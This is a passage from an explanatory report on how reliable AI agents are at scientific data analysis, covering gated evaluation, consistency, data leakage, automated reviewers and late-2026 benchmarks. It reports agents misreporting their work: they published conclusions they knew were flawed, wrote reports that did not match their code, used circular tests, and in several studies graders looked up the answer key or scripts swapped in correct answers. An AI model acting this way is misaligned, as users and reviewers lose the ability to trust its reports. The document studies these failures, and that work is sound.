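The longest task in the Earth system experiment has 23 steps. To get the whole task right 90% of the time, a system would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time. *BixBench3* (2026) suggests that errors accumulating over many steps may be one reason agents struggle with long biological analyses.

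Real steps are rarely independent. One misunderstanding, such as a wrong guess about units, can spoil five steps in the same run. The errors are then concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs are entirely correct than the table suggests. In the extreme case, if every run were either entirely right or entirely wrong, a 95% success rate per step would mean that 95% of runs succeed, whatever their length. An agent may also notice an early mistake and fix it, which again makes the table too pessimistic. But it may lose track of earlier decisions as the work gets longer, so that later steps fail more often than a short test would suggest.

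Evaluators can calculate the overall success rate exactly, without assuming that the steps are independent. For each step, they find the share of runs that pass among those that passed every earlier step, then multiply these shares together. The shares also show where runs fail, which a single final score doesn't.

### Paimon's gated evaluation

Park and colleagues measured conditional pass rates for Paimon on the lithium task. Each simulation takes about twelve hours, so 300 runs of each of four versions would have taken 14,400 hours. They avoided this by using gates, which are checkpoints between stages of the work.

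The task has five stages. Paimon prepares the mixture of molecules, brings it towards equilibrium using heavier hydrogen atoms, continues equilibrating it with normal hydrogen, runs the main simulation, and calculates how fast the lithium diffuses. At each stage, a model checks the simulation script against a list of criteria, or a program checks the numbers, or both. If the work passes, Paimon receives a precomputed output and goes on to the next stage without running the simulation. If it fails, the run counts as a failure at that stage.

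The four versions added one component at a time: first a shared file format in which each agent describes the data it hands over, then a committee of two models that reviews each piece of work, and finally a record of an earlier successful run. At low reasoning effort, the success rate rose from 29.7% for the first version to 74.7% for the full one, with 300 runs per version. At medium effort, the full version reached 90.0% over 100 runs on one solvent.

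| Version | Runs | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval | Average pass rate per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, low effort | 300 | 29.7% | 25–35% | 78% |
| All components, low effort | 300 | 74.7% | 69–79% | 94% |
| All components, medium effort | 100 | 90.0% | 83–94% | 98% |

The last column is the fifth root of the success rate, which is the per-stage rate that would give the same overall result if all five stages were equally hard, though they weren't. The file format helped mostly with the main simulation, where the agent had misread the previous stage's log and started from the wrong frame. The committee helped mostly at the end. Among runs that reached the last gate, it reduced the share that failed with a diffusion rate close enough to be probably believable (within a factor of two of the right one) from 17.8% to 7.5%.

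Gates make large samples practical, but they leave out some of what happens in real use. Every stage starts from a clean, precomputed output, so small inaccuracies that pass one gate can't accumulate in later stages. Gating also removes the simulation's own randomness. A failed gate ends the run, so the agent can't discover its mistake later.

Park and colleagues checked for such effects with the 30 full runs described in the section on severity. Four of the eight errors were of a type the gates test for. The other four were the poor fits that Paimon reported without extending the simulation, a borderline case that the gates never create. In three other runs, Paimon extended the simulation as instructed and got a converged result.

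The gates can also be too strict. In the published counts, one of the four errors the gates test for was benign when it occurred in a full run. A gated success rate is best for comparing versions of a system and finding its weak stages. Estimating how often users would receive a wrong result still requires some complete runs.

### Measuring consistency separately from success

Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as a separate property. They ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, and scored three kinds of consistency from 0 to 1.

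Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. So few runs slightly overstate the consistency of erratic agents, since an agent that succeeds half the time at random would average 0.2 instead of 0.

Trajectory consistency compares the actions an agent takes in different runs. One version compares how often each type of action occurs. The other compares the order of the actions, by counting the changes needed to turn one list into the other and dividing by the length of the longer list. Suppose one run loads the data, cleans them, averages and plots, while another loads, averages, cleans and plots. Both runs use each action once, so they score 1 on the first version. Turning one four-action list into the other takes two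 changes, so they score 0.5 on the second.

Resource consistency measures how stable quantities such as cost and running time are across runs. The score is e⁻ˣ, where x is the ratio of standard deviation to mean, averaged over these quantities. If the average ratio is 0.5, the score is 0.61.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest, from mid-2026. Agents took similar types of action from run to run, but the order varied much more. This may be harmless in a customer-service task, but order often matters in data analysis. For example, averaging before removing missing-data codes gives a wrong mean. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability, which also includes robustness and predictability, improved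 only slightly.

Neither benchmark consists of scientific analyses, and each model ran in only one harness per benchmark, so the scores may not carry over to scientific work or to other harnesses. Consistency is also no evidence of correctness. An agent that leaves out the area weights every time would score 1 for outcome consistency and be wrong in every run.

### What to report

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the following for each run: the task, the trial number, the software versions, the budget, the number of steps, how the run ended and the full harness configuration. It also recommends dividing the total cost, including failed attempts and human review, by the number of successes. The table below combines this advice with the measures from earlier sections, using numbers for an imaginary benchmark.

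| Report at least | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, harness, tools, prompts, temperature, number of repairs allowed |
| Limits | One hour and 16 GB of memory per run |
| Tasks and runs | 40 unrelated tasks, 5 runs each, 200 runs in total |
| Exclusions | 3 runs replaced after server failures, under a rule written beforehand |
| Execution success rate, E | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Task success rate, S | 120 of 200 (60%), 95% interval 48–72%, resampled by task |
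| Conditional correctness, C | 120 of 170 (71%) |
| At least one success in three | 78% |
| Success in all three | 42% |
| Severity of failures | 30 crashes, 15 obvious failures, 35 silent failures |
| Runs that passed each stage | Loading 190 of 200, cleaning 160 of 190, calculation 125 of 160, reporting 120 of 125 |
| Cost per correct result | $300 in total for 120 correct results, or $2.50 each |

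## Checking the method when there is no reference answer

A benchmark can report how many results are correct only because somebody already knows the answers. A scientist who gives an agent new data has no reference result to compare the output with. Even a reference result wouldn't be enough, because an invalid method can produce the same number as a valid one. Someone therefore has to check the method itself. This is hard partly because an error such as data leakage usually makes a result look better.

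### A leak that raises the score

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate, at admission, each patient's risk of dying in hospital. It gives an agent its past records and asks for the model with the best score. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds this task from simulated records in which about 8% of patients die. The columns include length of stay, procedures, and complications that developed after admission. All three depend partly on whether the patient died, and none is known at admission.

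One measure of such a model is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Roughly speaking, it averages the share of flagged patients who really die over all the thresholds at which the model could raise an alarm. Guessing gives about 0.08 here, the same as the death rate, and a perfect model gives 1. The leak then works as follows:

1. The analysis puts each patient in either the training data or the test data, never both.
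2. It fits a model to all the columns and scores about 0.45 on the test patients.
3. A checker asks when the hospital recorded each column, removes the three that came after admission, and refits the same model.
4. The score drops to 0.27.

The first two steps look like normal good practice, but the result is still invalid. Holding back test patients doesn't expose the leak, because their records are complete too. Rerunning the script gives the same 0.45. The problem would appear only at admission, when the three columns are blank.

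Without a reference answer, a score of 0.45 looks better than 0.27. But an invalid model could pass even when there is a reference answer. In the same tests, a logistic regression with no leaked columns scored 0.33. If an expert had made that the reference result, a weaker model with a little leaked information could also reach 0.33, and a grader that compared only the scores would accept it.

Leakage is also hard to spot from the more common ROC-AUC, which rose by only about 0.06 and never exceeded 0.86. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy and near-perfect classification among the typical signs of leakage, but an ROC-AUC of 0.86 is not unusually high or near-perfect. In 430,731 real hospital admissions, leaked columns similarly added 0.07 to the ROC-AUC and 0.38 to the AUPRC. Even the 0.07 increase is well above the average of 0.024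 that Sharma measured for the kind of leakage that inflated results most in that comparison.

A reference result from a published paper can itself be affected by data leakage. *REFORMS* (2023), a checklist for reporting machine-learning results, cites a survey that found leakage in hundreds of papers across 17 fields. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) re-examined papers on predicting civil wars. Every paper that claimed complex models beat logistic regression failed to reproduce because of leakage that readers could not have detected from the paper alone. The complex models turned out not to be substantively better.

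### When agents use the leaked columns

Bao and colleagues gave the simulated task to several agents with two versions of the instructions. One asked for the highest ROC-AUC and didn't specify when the prediction would be made. The other added that the model had to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later.

| Model and month of test | Leaked without the rule | Leaked with the rule |
|---|---|---|
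| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The newer models followed the rule when it was written down, but ten runs without a leak are still compatible with a leak rate of up to 31%. The August results are weaker evidence because the full records of those runs no longer exist.

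The results in the left-hand column partly reflect the instruction, which doesn't tell the agent when the prediction will be made. The agent has to infer that it shouldn't use length of stay, whereas a clinical statistician would probably ask about the timing. In a separate chat test, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaked columns under both instructions, so a model can infer the rule, but users can't rely on it to do so.

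A system can choose leaked columns without using a language model. Bao and colleagues also ran forward selection, an old procedure that repeatedly adds whichever column raises the validation score most. It selected all three leaked columns in all ten simulated datasets, and it selected the same three when they had it maximize AUPRC instead of ROC-AUC. Any system that only optimizes a score will tend to do this, so switching to a different score doesn't help.

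### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Leakage is only one kind of invalid method. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for others in complete research projects. They made 100 tasks from published papers, each giving the open problem but not the outcome, and ran eight combinations of model and harness once on each task. The agent had to plan the study, write and run the code, interpret the results, write a report and review its own work. A judge agent then read the code, logs, data and report from all 800 runs and labeled the failures using a list of 45 patterns that experts had compiled from complete runs.

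| Failure | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a critical flaw in its work and reported the conclusion anyway | 82.5% |
| The report described a method that the code didn't carry out | 72.1% |
| The agent validated its result by a circular test or another shortcut | 69.0% |
| The result was right for the wrong reason | 43.8% |

A circular test is one that can't fail, such as testing a theory on data simulated from that theory. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of all labels.

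One task asked for a model that learns to solve differential equations from examples. The task notes mentioned that one equation has the exact solution sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without fitting a model or reading the training data, and the formula's error was close to zero. The answer is correct, but it provides no evidence that the agent can learn solutions from data, which was the point of the task.

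In another run, the agent compared a simple model for forecasting heating and cooling loads with a neural network and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The arithmetic was right, but the neural network explained only 7.6% of the variation in the data, hardly better than always predicting the average, so it had evidently failed to train. The agent wrote in its review that the headline finding was uninterpretable, but still opened the abstract with it. Retraining the network or adding a trivial baseline would have taken one line of code.

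On 50 runs that experts had also labeled, the judge found 81% of the failures, and 85% of its labels were right. Its missed failures and wrong labels roughly cancel in the total count, but they may not cancel within a given pattern. Fei and colleagues published no agreement figures by pattern, and they are less confident in the group of patterns that includes the 82.5% figure.

Better models seem able to avoid mismatches between report and code. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), 52% of the checks comparing AI-written papers with their code failed, but the rate was 0% for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 28% for Claude Opus 5.5 and between 56% and 84% for six other agents. The length of the runs didn't explain the differences. Fei and colleagues had earlier expected that stronger models wouldn't fix the problem, because unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems they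 examined.

A faithful report can still describe a bad method. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents open research problems from 15 papers and found no valid submission among the 135 they produced. The grading was strict, since missing a single requirement made a submission fail. When agents needed to meet only 90% of the integrity requirements, three passed the integrity check in 60% to 87% of their submissions and the other six never did. Of the 135 submissions, 120 missed at least one requirement about method or protocol.

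### One eye study, analyzed again

When a published study includes its data and code, evaluators can compare an AI's numbers and its method with the study's separately. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) did this with 12 years of treatment records for 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes, Chat (which can't run scripts by itself), Code (which runs them on the user's computer) and Cowork (which has the most freedom). Each run used one of three prompts. The first supplied the data and asked for research questions, the second supplied the aims and asked the model to plan and run an analysis, and the third supplied a detailed plan to carry out. Each combination of mode and prompt was repeated three times, for a total of 27 runs.

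The evaluation covered five stages: research questions, the analysis plan, data preparation, the statistics and the written interpretation. The agent planned well, choosing the right statistical framework in all nine of its plans, but problems first appeared in the code.

One analysis measured how long eyes took to reach a vision score of 70 letters on a standard chart. A hazard ratio of 1.434 means eyes starting with five more letters reached the target at 1.434 times the rate. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs that the model puts in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

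| | Eyes included | Hazard ratio per five letters | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Five Chat and Code runs with the agent's own plan | 5,794 | 1.436 | 0.749 |
| A Cowork run with the agent's own plan | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| A Cowork run with the supplied plan | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |

The runs in the second row match the published numbers almost perfectly, even though they left out 184 eyes because of a wrong inequality sign. (They reported a ratio of 1.075 per letter, which is 1.075⁵, or 1.436, per five letters.) On the severity scale, this error would count as benign for this particular result, but we can tell only by comparing it with the published analysis. In another dataset, leaving out the patients at the boundary might change the result.

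The run in the last row would have looked best to a user without a reference answer, since it had the highest concordance. The concordance was that high because the script split the patients' histories into far too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. For a different outcome, the same run reversed the direction of an effect, and its output included a confident explanation of the paradox.

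A detailed plan corrected the inequality in seven of the eight runs that finished, but not the statistical model. The plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the formula and explained why, but all eight runs included it. In four of them, the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, while in the other four it stayed within 0.01 of the published value. A grader that checked only the hazard ratio would therefore have caught this mistake in only four of the eight runs.

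Better plans did not reliably lead to better code. The two best plans led to the worst scripts, and the vaguest plan led to an accurate choice of patients. With so few runs this may be chance, but a reviewer's approval of a plan doesn't show that the analysis is correct.

The published analysis itself violated an assumption of its statistical model and ignored that two eyes can belong to one patient. The agents repeated both faults without testing for them, although they ran diagnostic tests in 17 of 18 later runs when told to. These results come from one cleaned dataset and one AI model that newer ones have surpassed, so the error rates are less informative than the kinds of error.

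### Seven checks against two errors

Scientists can test a method in several ways without knowing the answer, but none of these tests catches every error. Two errors from this reference illustrate this limit. One is the regional temperature mean without area weights, and the other is the hospital model that uses length of stay.

| Check | Unweighted mean | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data with a known answer | Catches it if the values vary with latitude | Catches it only if simulated stays depend on who dies |
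| Budgets and units | Misses it | Misses it |
| Shuffled labels | Doesn't apply | Misses it |
| Independent reimplementation | Catches it if the second analyst uses weights | Catches it if the second analyst drops the column |
| Rebuilding the code from the written workflow | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| Recording time of each column | Doesn't apply | Catches it |
| Expert review of the script | Catches it if the expert reads the averaging step | Catches it if the expert asks when the value was known |

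**Simulated data.** The analyst runs the agent's script on data constructed so that the correct answer is known. To test a global mean, for example, the analyst can fill each grid cell with the squared sine of its latitude. The true area average is 1/3, but a script that doesn't weight cells by area returns about 1/2. Filling every cell with the same temperature wouldn't reveal this error, because any weighted average would return that temperature. The data have to vary in a way that exposes the error, so this check works best for errors that somebody has already thought of.

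Random noise can serve the same purpose. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) randomly changed 20% of the labels in a two-class test set, so that no method without leakage could be expected to score above 80%. A clearly higher score would have revealed leakage. One system scored 77.7%, and another, The AI Scientist v2, showed none of the kinds of leakage the researchers had defined. But some of the resulting papers did not disclose that the system had used only a subset of the data or had generated new data, which a ceiling on accuracy can't reveal.

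**Budgets and units.** Many quantities have to add up, and checking that they do can expose errors. Over any period, the rain that falls on a river basin equals evaporation plus runoff plus the change in stored water. A script breaks this balance if it drops runoff, as some repaired scripts in the Earth system experiment did. It also breaks the balance if it leaves one term in millimeters per second when the others are in millimeters per day, which makes that term 86,400 times too small. The check does not catch the unweighted mean, because terms that balance in every cell also balance in any average of the cells, including a wrong one. Nor does it catch leakage in the hospital model, where nothing has to add up.

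Simple counts belong here too. The eye study's extra 47,139 rows would have been obvious to anyone who knew roughly how many to expect.

**Shuffled labels.** The analyst randomly reassigns the outcomes among the patients and reruns the whole analysis. Nothing real is left to predict, so the ROC-AUC should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher, the analysis is using the test patients' outcomes somewhere, for example when it chooses the best input columns. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues) proposes two related checks that alter the data in reasonable ways to see whether an agent can reliably tell signal from noise.

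Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal the leak in the hospital model. It breaks the link between death and length of stay along with every other link to the labels, so the score falls to 0.5, as it would for a sound analysis. The test detects code that misuses the labels, but not columns containing values that weren't known at prediction time.

In an independent reimplementation, a second analyst, human or AI, answers the same question without seeing the first script. Disagreement between the two results exposes coding mistakes and choices that the instruction left open. But different models often make the same mistakes, and repeated runs of one model do so even more often. In the eye study, seven of the nine runs with the agent's own plan had the wrong number of eyes, 5,794, and only two had the correct 5,978, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong answer. Somebody has to investigate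 why the results disagree.

A reader who is given a plain-language description of an analysis needs to know that the code matches it. *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two models. The analyst model writes a workflow, code and a conclusion. The inspector model receives the workflow and minimal context, such as the filenames, and uses them to write new code. If both programs give the same result, the workflow counts as reproducible, and a person can review it instead of reading the code.

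In a trial on 1,032 tasks with five models from 2024 and 2025, reproducible solutions were more often correct. When an analyst redid the solutions that had failed the reproducibility test, average accuracy rose by about four percentage points.

A reproducible solution can still be wrong. On the hardest of the three sets of tasks, the best setup had a reproducibility rate of 71.6%, but no setup got more than 35.6% of the answers right, so at least half of the best setup's reproducible solutions must have been wrong. Correct solutions can also fail the test. On the easiest set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 80.6% of the answers right on average, but at most 53.5% of its solutions were reproducible, so at least 27% were correct but not reproducible.

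These errors follow from the design. A workflow that lists length of stay among the inputs leads both models to the same invalid result, and Zeng and colleagues warn that the analyst and inspector can be wrong in the same way. The test is better suited to catching scripts that depart from their plan, like the ones that included the number of injections. It catches these only if the inspector follows the plan more closely than the analyst did and the departure changes the result.

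In the worked case, Bao and colleagues record when the information in each input column becomes available, and a program flags any input that comes after the time of prediction. An input calculated from others gets the latest of their times, and one with no stated origin fails automatically. The last rule matters because, in an early test, a Claude model had used a leaked column to calculate a new variable.

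Checking column names is much less reliable than checking where the columns come from. When Bao and colleagues gave the leaked columns innocent names, such as "severity index" for length of stay, a name filter that had caught the leak in all ten datasets caught it in none. The origin check still caught it every time. However, that check accepts whatever origin the agent declares, so it misses leaks when the declaration is false. It also misses leakage from the way the code prepares the data. Independent clinicians haven't yet confirmed the recording times the check relies on.

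An expert who reviews the script can in principle catch all of these errors, because the code shows the inequality sign, whether weights are missing, and the list of inputs. The eye study recommends comparing the model's formula with the plan line by line, and checking the rules for including patients and the number of rows. It also notes that a careful check takes up much of the time the agent saved. Experts overlook things too, and the code may not show when a hospital filled in a column.

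The reviewer should also check how each error affects the final report. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) examined 32 failures in which an agent had invalid evidence and should have held back. In 17 of them, the agent reported a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence ruled out. In the other 15, it left the invalid figure out of the report or used an alternative that experts accepted, so a reviewer who read only the code would have judged these errors to be more serious than they were.

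### How well automated reviewers find errors

Nobody can read every script if agents produce thousands of studies. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, economists at the University of Zurich, had this problem with a project that generated 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies between January and April 2026. They wanted a model to look for errors, so they needed to know how reliable it would be.

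Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, wrote a codebook called CRED that classifies the errors a policy evaluation can contain. They then tested automated reviewers on papers with known errors and measured each reviewer's recall, the share of those errors it found. They ran 80 setups on papers with one error each, 18 on papers with two, and 10 repeatedly to see whether the results were stable.

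| Time | Best recall on papers with one error |
|---|---|
| About 18 months earlier | About 30% |
| February 2026 | About 83% |
| July 2026 | 99% |

OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol achieved the 99%. The lowest price of a weaker reviewer, with 50% recall, also fell about 90-fold in a year.

A reviewer that objects to everything has a recall of 100%, so a user also needs to know its precision, the share of its objections that are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a certain error, and a reviewer finds 99 of them but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the 900 sound papers. It flags 189 papers, and its precision is only 52%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the precision of an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. The 99% recall and the precision result therefore come from different models and can't be combined into a single claim about either.

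Papers with one known error are also easier to check than real ones. Recall fell when a paper contained several errors, and the judge in the AutoResearch study assigned an average of 16 failure labels per run. Planting an error in an otherwise sound paper can also leave a contradiction that reveals it, such as a number in the text that differs from the table. But when an agent misunderstands the data at the start, its code, table and text may all agree.

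A benchmark of this kind can measure only the errors in its classification. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott describe CRED as an early version that will grow, and they don't claim that it covers everything. They also found that the reviewers' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether the reviewers were right, so users can't yet rely on it to pick out the doubtful cases and send only those to a person.

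### Reviewers that run the code

Running the script, rather than only reading the paper, makes a large difference to a review. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a journal founded by AI agents. For twelve weeks in 2026, 35 laboratories let 936 agents write studies, share their data and code, and review one another's work. Most of the studies concerned small language models, so other agents could rerun the experiments.

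The journal's ordinary referees read only the text. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts (69%), but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63%) because the corrected text openly mentioned the limitation. An objection from such a referee is therefore almost no evidence that a flaw is still there. The 1,408 reviews cost only $52.65 in total.

While these referees were stopped for lack of credit, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one study, the program that checked the answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor's warning led another agent to audit its own submission, where it found leaked benchmark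 answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 cases where the referee had called the problem major (49%), and in 24 of the 120 where it was minor (20%). The criticisms were therefore useful for deciding what to test, but unreliable as judgments on the studies. These rates apply only to studies that had drawn a criticism and aren't estimates for all 936.

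Recomputing a number is a weaker test than rerunning the analysis with a change. In separate audits, agents recalculated main findings from the saved output files and reproduced every one they tried. This kind of audit would also reproduce the hospital model's 0.45. The guest editor's scripts were more informative because each tested how the conclusion would change if a specific objection were right.

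Running code helped less with interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Many agents also ran on the same few families of models and had the same blind spots.

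## How much analysis can be left to AI unattended

Automated reviewers can overlook the same errors as the agents they check, so a scientist still has to decide which results to use without checking them closely. Benchmark scores help with that decision by measuring how often an agent succeeds, but they don't measure how much harm an unnoticed failure would do or how long someone would need to catch it.

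### Benchmark results in late 2026

The Terminal-Bench team released a scientific counterpart, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, in August 2026. It has 70 tasks from researchers' own work, and a run succeeds if the agent's output passes the task's tests. At launch, nine models each tried every task three times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 30.0% in Claude Code, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

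The best score on *Terminal-Bench-Science* more than doubled within weeks. On the leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, which sponsors the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra in Codex scores 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scores 63.3%. Both models came out in September and are the newest listed. If the listed costs cover all 210 runs, the AI cost per successful run fell from $111 with Opus 5 to $35 with Astra.

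Part of the rise may come from how the team chose the tasks. Reviewers rejected tasks that the best summer models already solved easily, and accepted only 70 of 920 proposals. Such screening lowers the scores of the models used for it more than the scores of later models. It can't explain most of the rise, though, because other September models, such as Grok 4.7 at 14.3%, still scored low.

Astra's leaderboard score is 68.1% ± 3.2, where 3.2 points is one standard error if all 210 runs are independent. The 95% interval is then 62–74%, but it would be 57–79% if the three runs of each task always ended the same way. The gap of about five points between Astra and Opus 5.5 is therefore weak evidence that Astra is better.

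Scores also depend on the test setup. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 40% on the leaderboard but 52.6% in Anthropic's own tests, according to the software company Vellum. OpenAI's own figure for Astra is slightly lower than the leaderboard's. The Next Web (2026) reports that figure as 64.6% on a science workflow benchmark. This is evidently the same benchmark, since the article gives Sol's score as 22.4%.

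The tasks are also varied, and not all of them are data analysis. In one, an agent classifies 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite data and an expert's written protocol. In another, it proves a mathematical inequality in a form that a computer can check. Astra succeeded in 80% of its runs in the mathematical sciences but only about 60% of those in the life and physical sciences. Without the mathematical tasks, its overall success rate would be 64%.

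*BixBench3* comes closer to giving the agent a whole study. Each of its 20 tasks comes from a published biology paper. The agent receives the raw data, the research objective, and the tools and settings to use, and has to produce between 4 and 14 output files. A program scores each file against the published version on one or more measures, such as whether it lists the right genes and how closely the numbers agree. The program then multiplies the scores, and the file passes if the product is at least 0.80. A file scored on three measures therefore needs about 0.93 on each if its three scores are equal.

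In August 2026, 13 models tried each task once in a simple harness, with a 24-hour limit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 0.48, just ahead of Kimi K3 at 0.47. The score is the average share of files that passed, so Sol got at most 48% of the studies entirely right. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41, partly because it put some files in the wrong format, which a person could probably have fixed quickly.

The pass mark may also be too strict. Experts rated 25 files, and the pass mark is the average score, 0.80, of those they considered faithful to the original finding. Some of these files would therefore fail unless nearly all of them scored very close to 0.80.

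The AI did worst on large datasets. The average score was 0.37 for tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data and 0.10 for those with more than 100 GB. The pass rate did not fall steadily as the number of processing steps increased. Files one step from the raw data passed 30% of the time, files two steps away 44%, and files three or more steps away 24%. Processing the raw data seems to be hard in itself, because if errors only accumulated from step to step, the two-step files should have passed less often than the one-step files.

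*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tests whether agents can both choose experiments and analyze them. The benchmark has six campaigns based on published laboratory work. In each, the agent orders measurements in batches, receives the results, and then submits a program that predicts how untested designs would perform. A run succeeds only if the agent finds enough good designs and its program ranks untested ones well enough. In an enzyme campaign, for example, the agent can measure 384 of 20,000 variants and must find at least 190 good ones from at least 175 families. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good variants but from only 142 families, so the run failed.

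GPT-6 Astra in Codex succeeded in 13 of 18 runs (72%, 95% interval 49–88%). Across all ten systems, 51 of 180 runs (28%) succeeded. Every run finished and produced a program in the right format, so the execution success rate, E, was 100%, and none of the 129 failures would have shown up as a crash or a missing file.

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, tested work on simulation code. Their ScienceIDE-Hard set has 85 tasks from five research programs in fields such as astrophysics and ocean modeling. The agent has an hour to repair a defect or write a missing part of the code. Hidden checks then compare the simulation's output with a reference. The usual check requires

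|c − r| ≤ a + ρ|r|

where c is the new value, r is the reference value, and a and ρ set the absolute and relative tolerances. If tiny numerical differences would grow too large for this comparison, the check uses quantities such as totals and distributions.

A run succeeds only with a perfect score. If the agent raises a defective program's agreement from 60% to 80%, the partial score is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.5, and the run counts as a failure. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1% of the tasks with one attempt each. Opus 5 averaged 64.6% and GPT-6 Astra 63.1% over at least three attempts per task. The order depends on the time available. After ten minutes, Astra had solved 49.6% and Fable 25.9%, and Fable moved ahead only after about half an hour.

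| Benchmark and date | Best result | Harness | Runs by that model | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 30.0% | Claude Code | 210 | Runs that pass the task's tests |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 68.1% | Codex | 210 | Runs that pass the task's tests |
| BixBench3, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 48% | Simple loop with five tools | 20 | Output files close enough to the published ones |
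| Autonomous Science Bench, autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Codex | 18 | Runs with enough good designs and a good enough ranking |
| ScienceIDE-Hard, autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67.1% | A coding agent (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI) | 85 | Tasks with full agreement on every hidden check |

These percentages come from different tests and can't be compared directly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 48% on BixBench3 and 55% on ScienceIDE-Hard. The order of models also changes between tests. Fable 5.1 was 28 points behind Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science but four points ahead on ScienceIDE-Hard.

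The trend within a single benchmark is more informative, and it is steep. As recently as April, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that frontier models scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics papers. On a set of questions about Earth observation, agents were 33% accurate and their code failed 58% of the time. Agents had nearly solved CORE-Bench by then, but its tasks supply the original paper's code, while BixBench3 requires the agent to write its own.

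### Measuring the automation itself

A success rate doesn't show how much human work remains. Four other measures do, and each can mislead if an evaluator reports it alone.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance without correction | Results a qualified person accepts unchanged, divided by all runs | A hasty reviewer accepts too much |
| Interventions per task | Times a person corrects, redirects or restarts the agent, divided by tasks | Zero can mean that nobody looked |
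| Reviewer time | Hours spent checking, including time on rejected results, divided by runs | It leaves out the time spent writing instructions |
| Cost per accepted result | AI costs plus reviewer costs, divided by accepted results | It treats every accepted result as correct |

All four benchmarks report AI costs, but none reports the cost of a human check, because programs did the grading. Including that cost can change which model is cheapest. In Wen and Liu's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.38 per run and succeeded 28% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra cost $10.57 and succeeded 72% of the time. Before any human checking, Luna cost $1.38 per success and Astra $14.63.

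If a specialist spends an hour checking each result, at $100 an hour, and always judges it correctly, each success costs $361 with Luna and $153 with Astra, because the specialist has to reject so many of Luna's results. Astra is cheaper when a check costs more than about $6, which pays for less than four minutes of the specialist's time.

Reviewer time also determines whether automation saves any work. If a person has to redo every rejected analysis by hand, then

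hours saved = hours by hand × share accepted − hours of instruction and review

Wen and Liu estimate that an expert would need 8 to 12 hours for one of their campaigns. If the expert needs 10 hours, and it takes half an hour to instruct the agent and two hours to review its work, the agent saves 4.7 hours per campaign at 72% acceptance and 18 minutes at 28%. Below 25%, using the agent takes more time than it saves.

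*FARS* (2026) reports human reviews of papers produced by a fully automated research system. Between 21 March and 12 April 2026, people wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. Only 16 papers (11.4%) had an average rating of 6 or higher, the acceptance threshold at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and 39.3% averaged 4 or higher. An integrity audit flagged problems in 39 of the papers.

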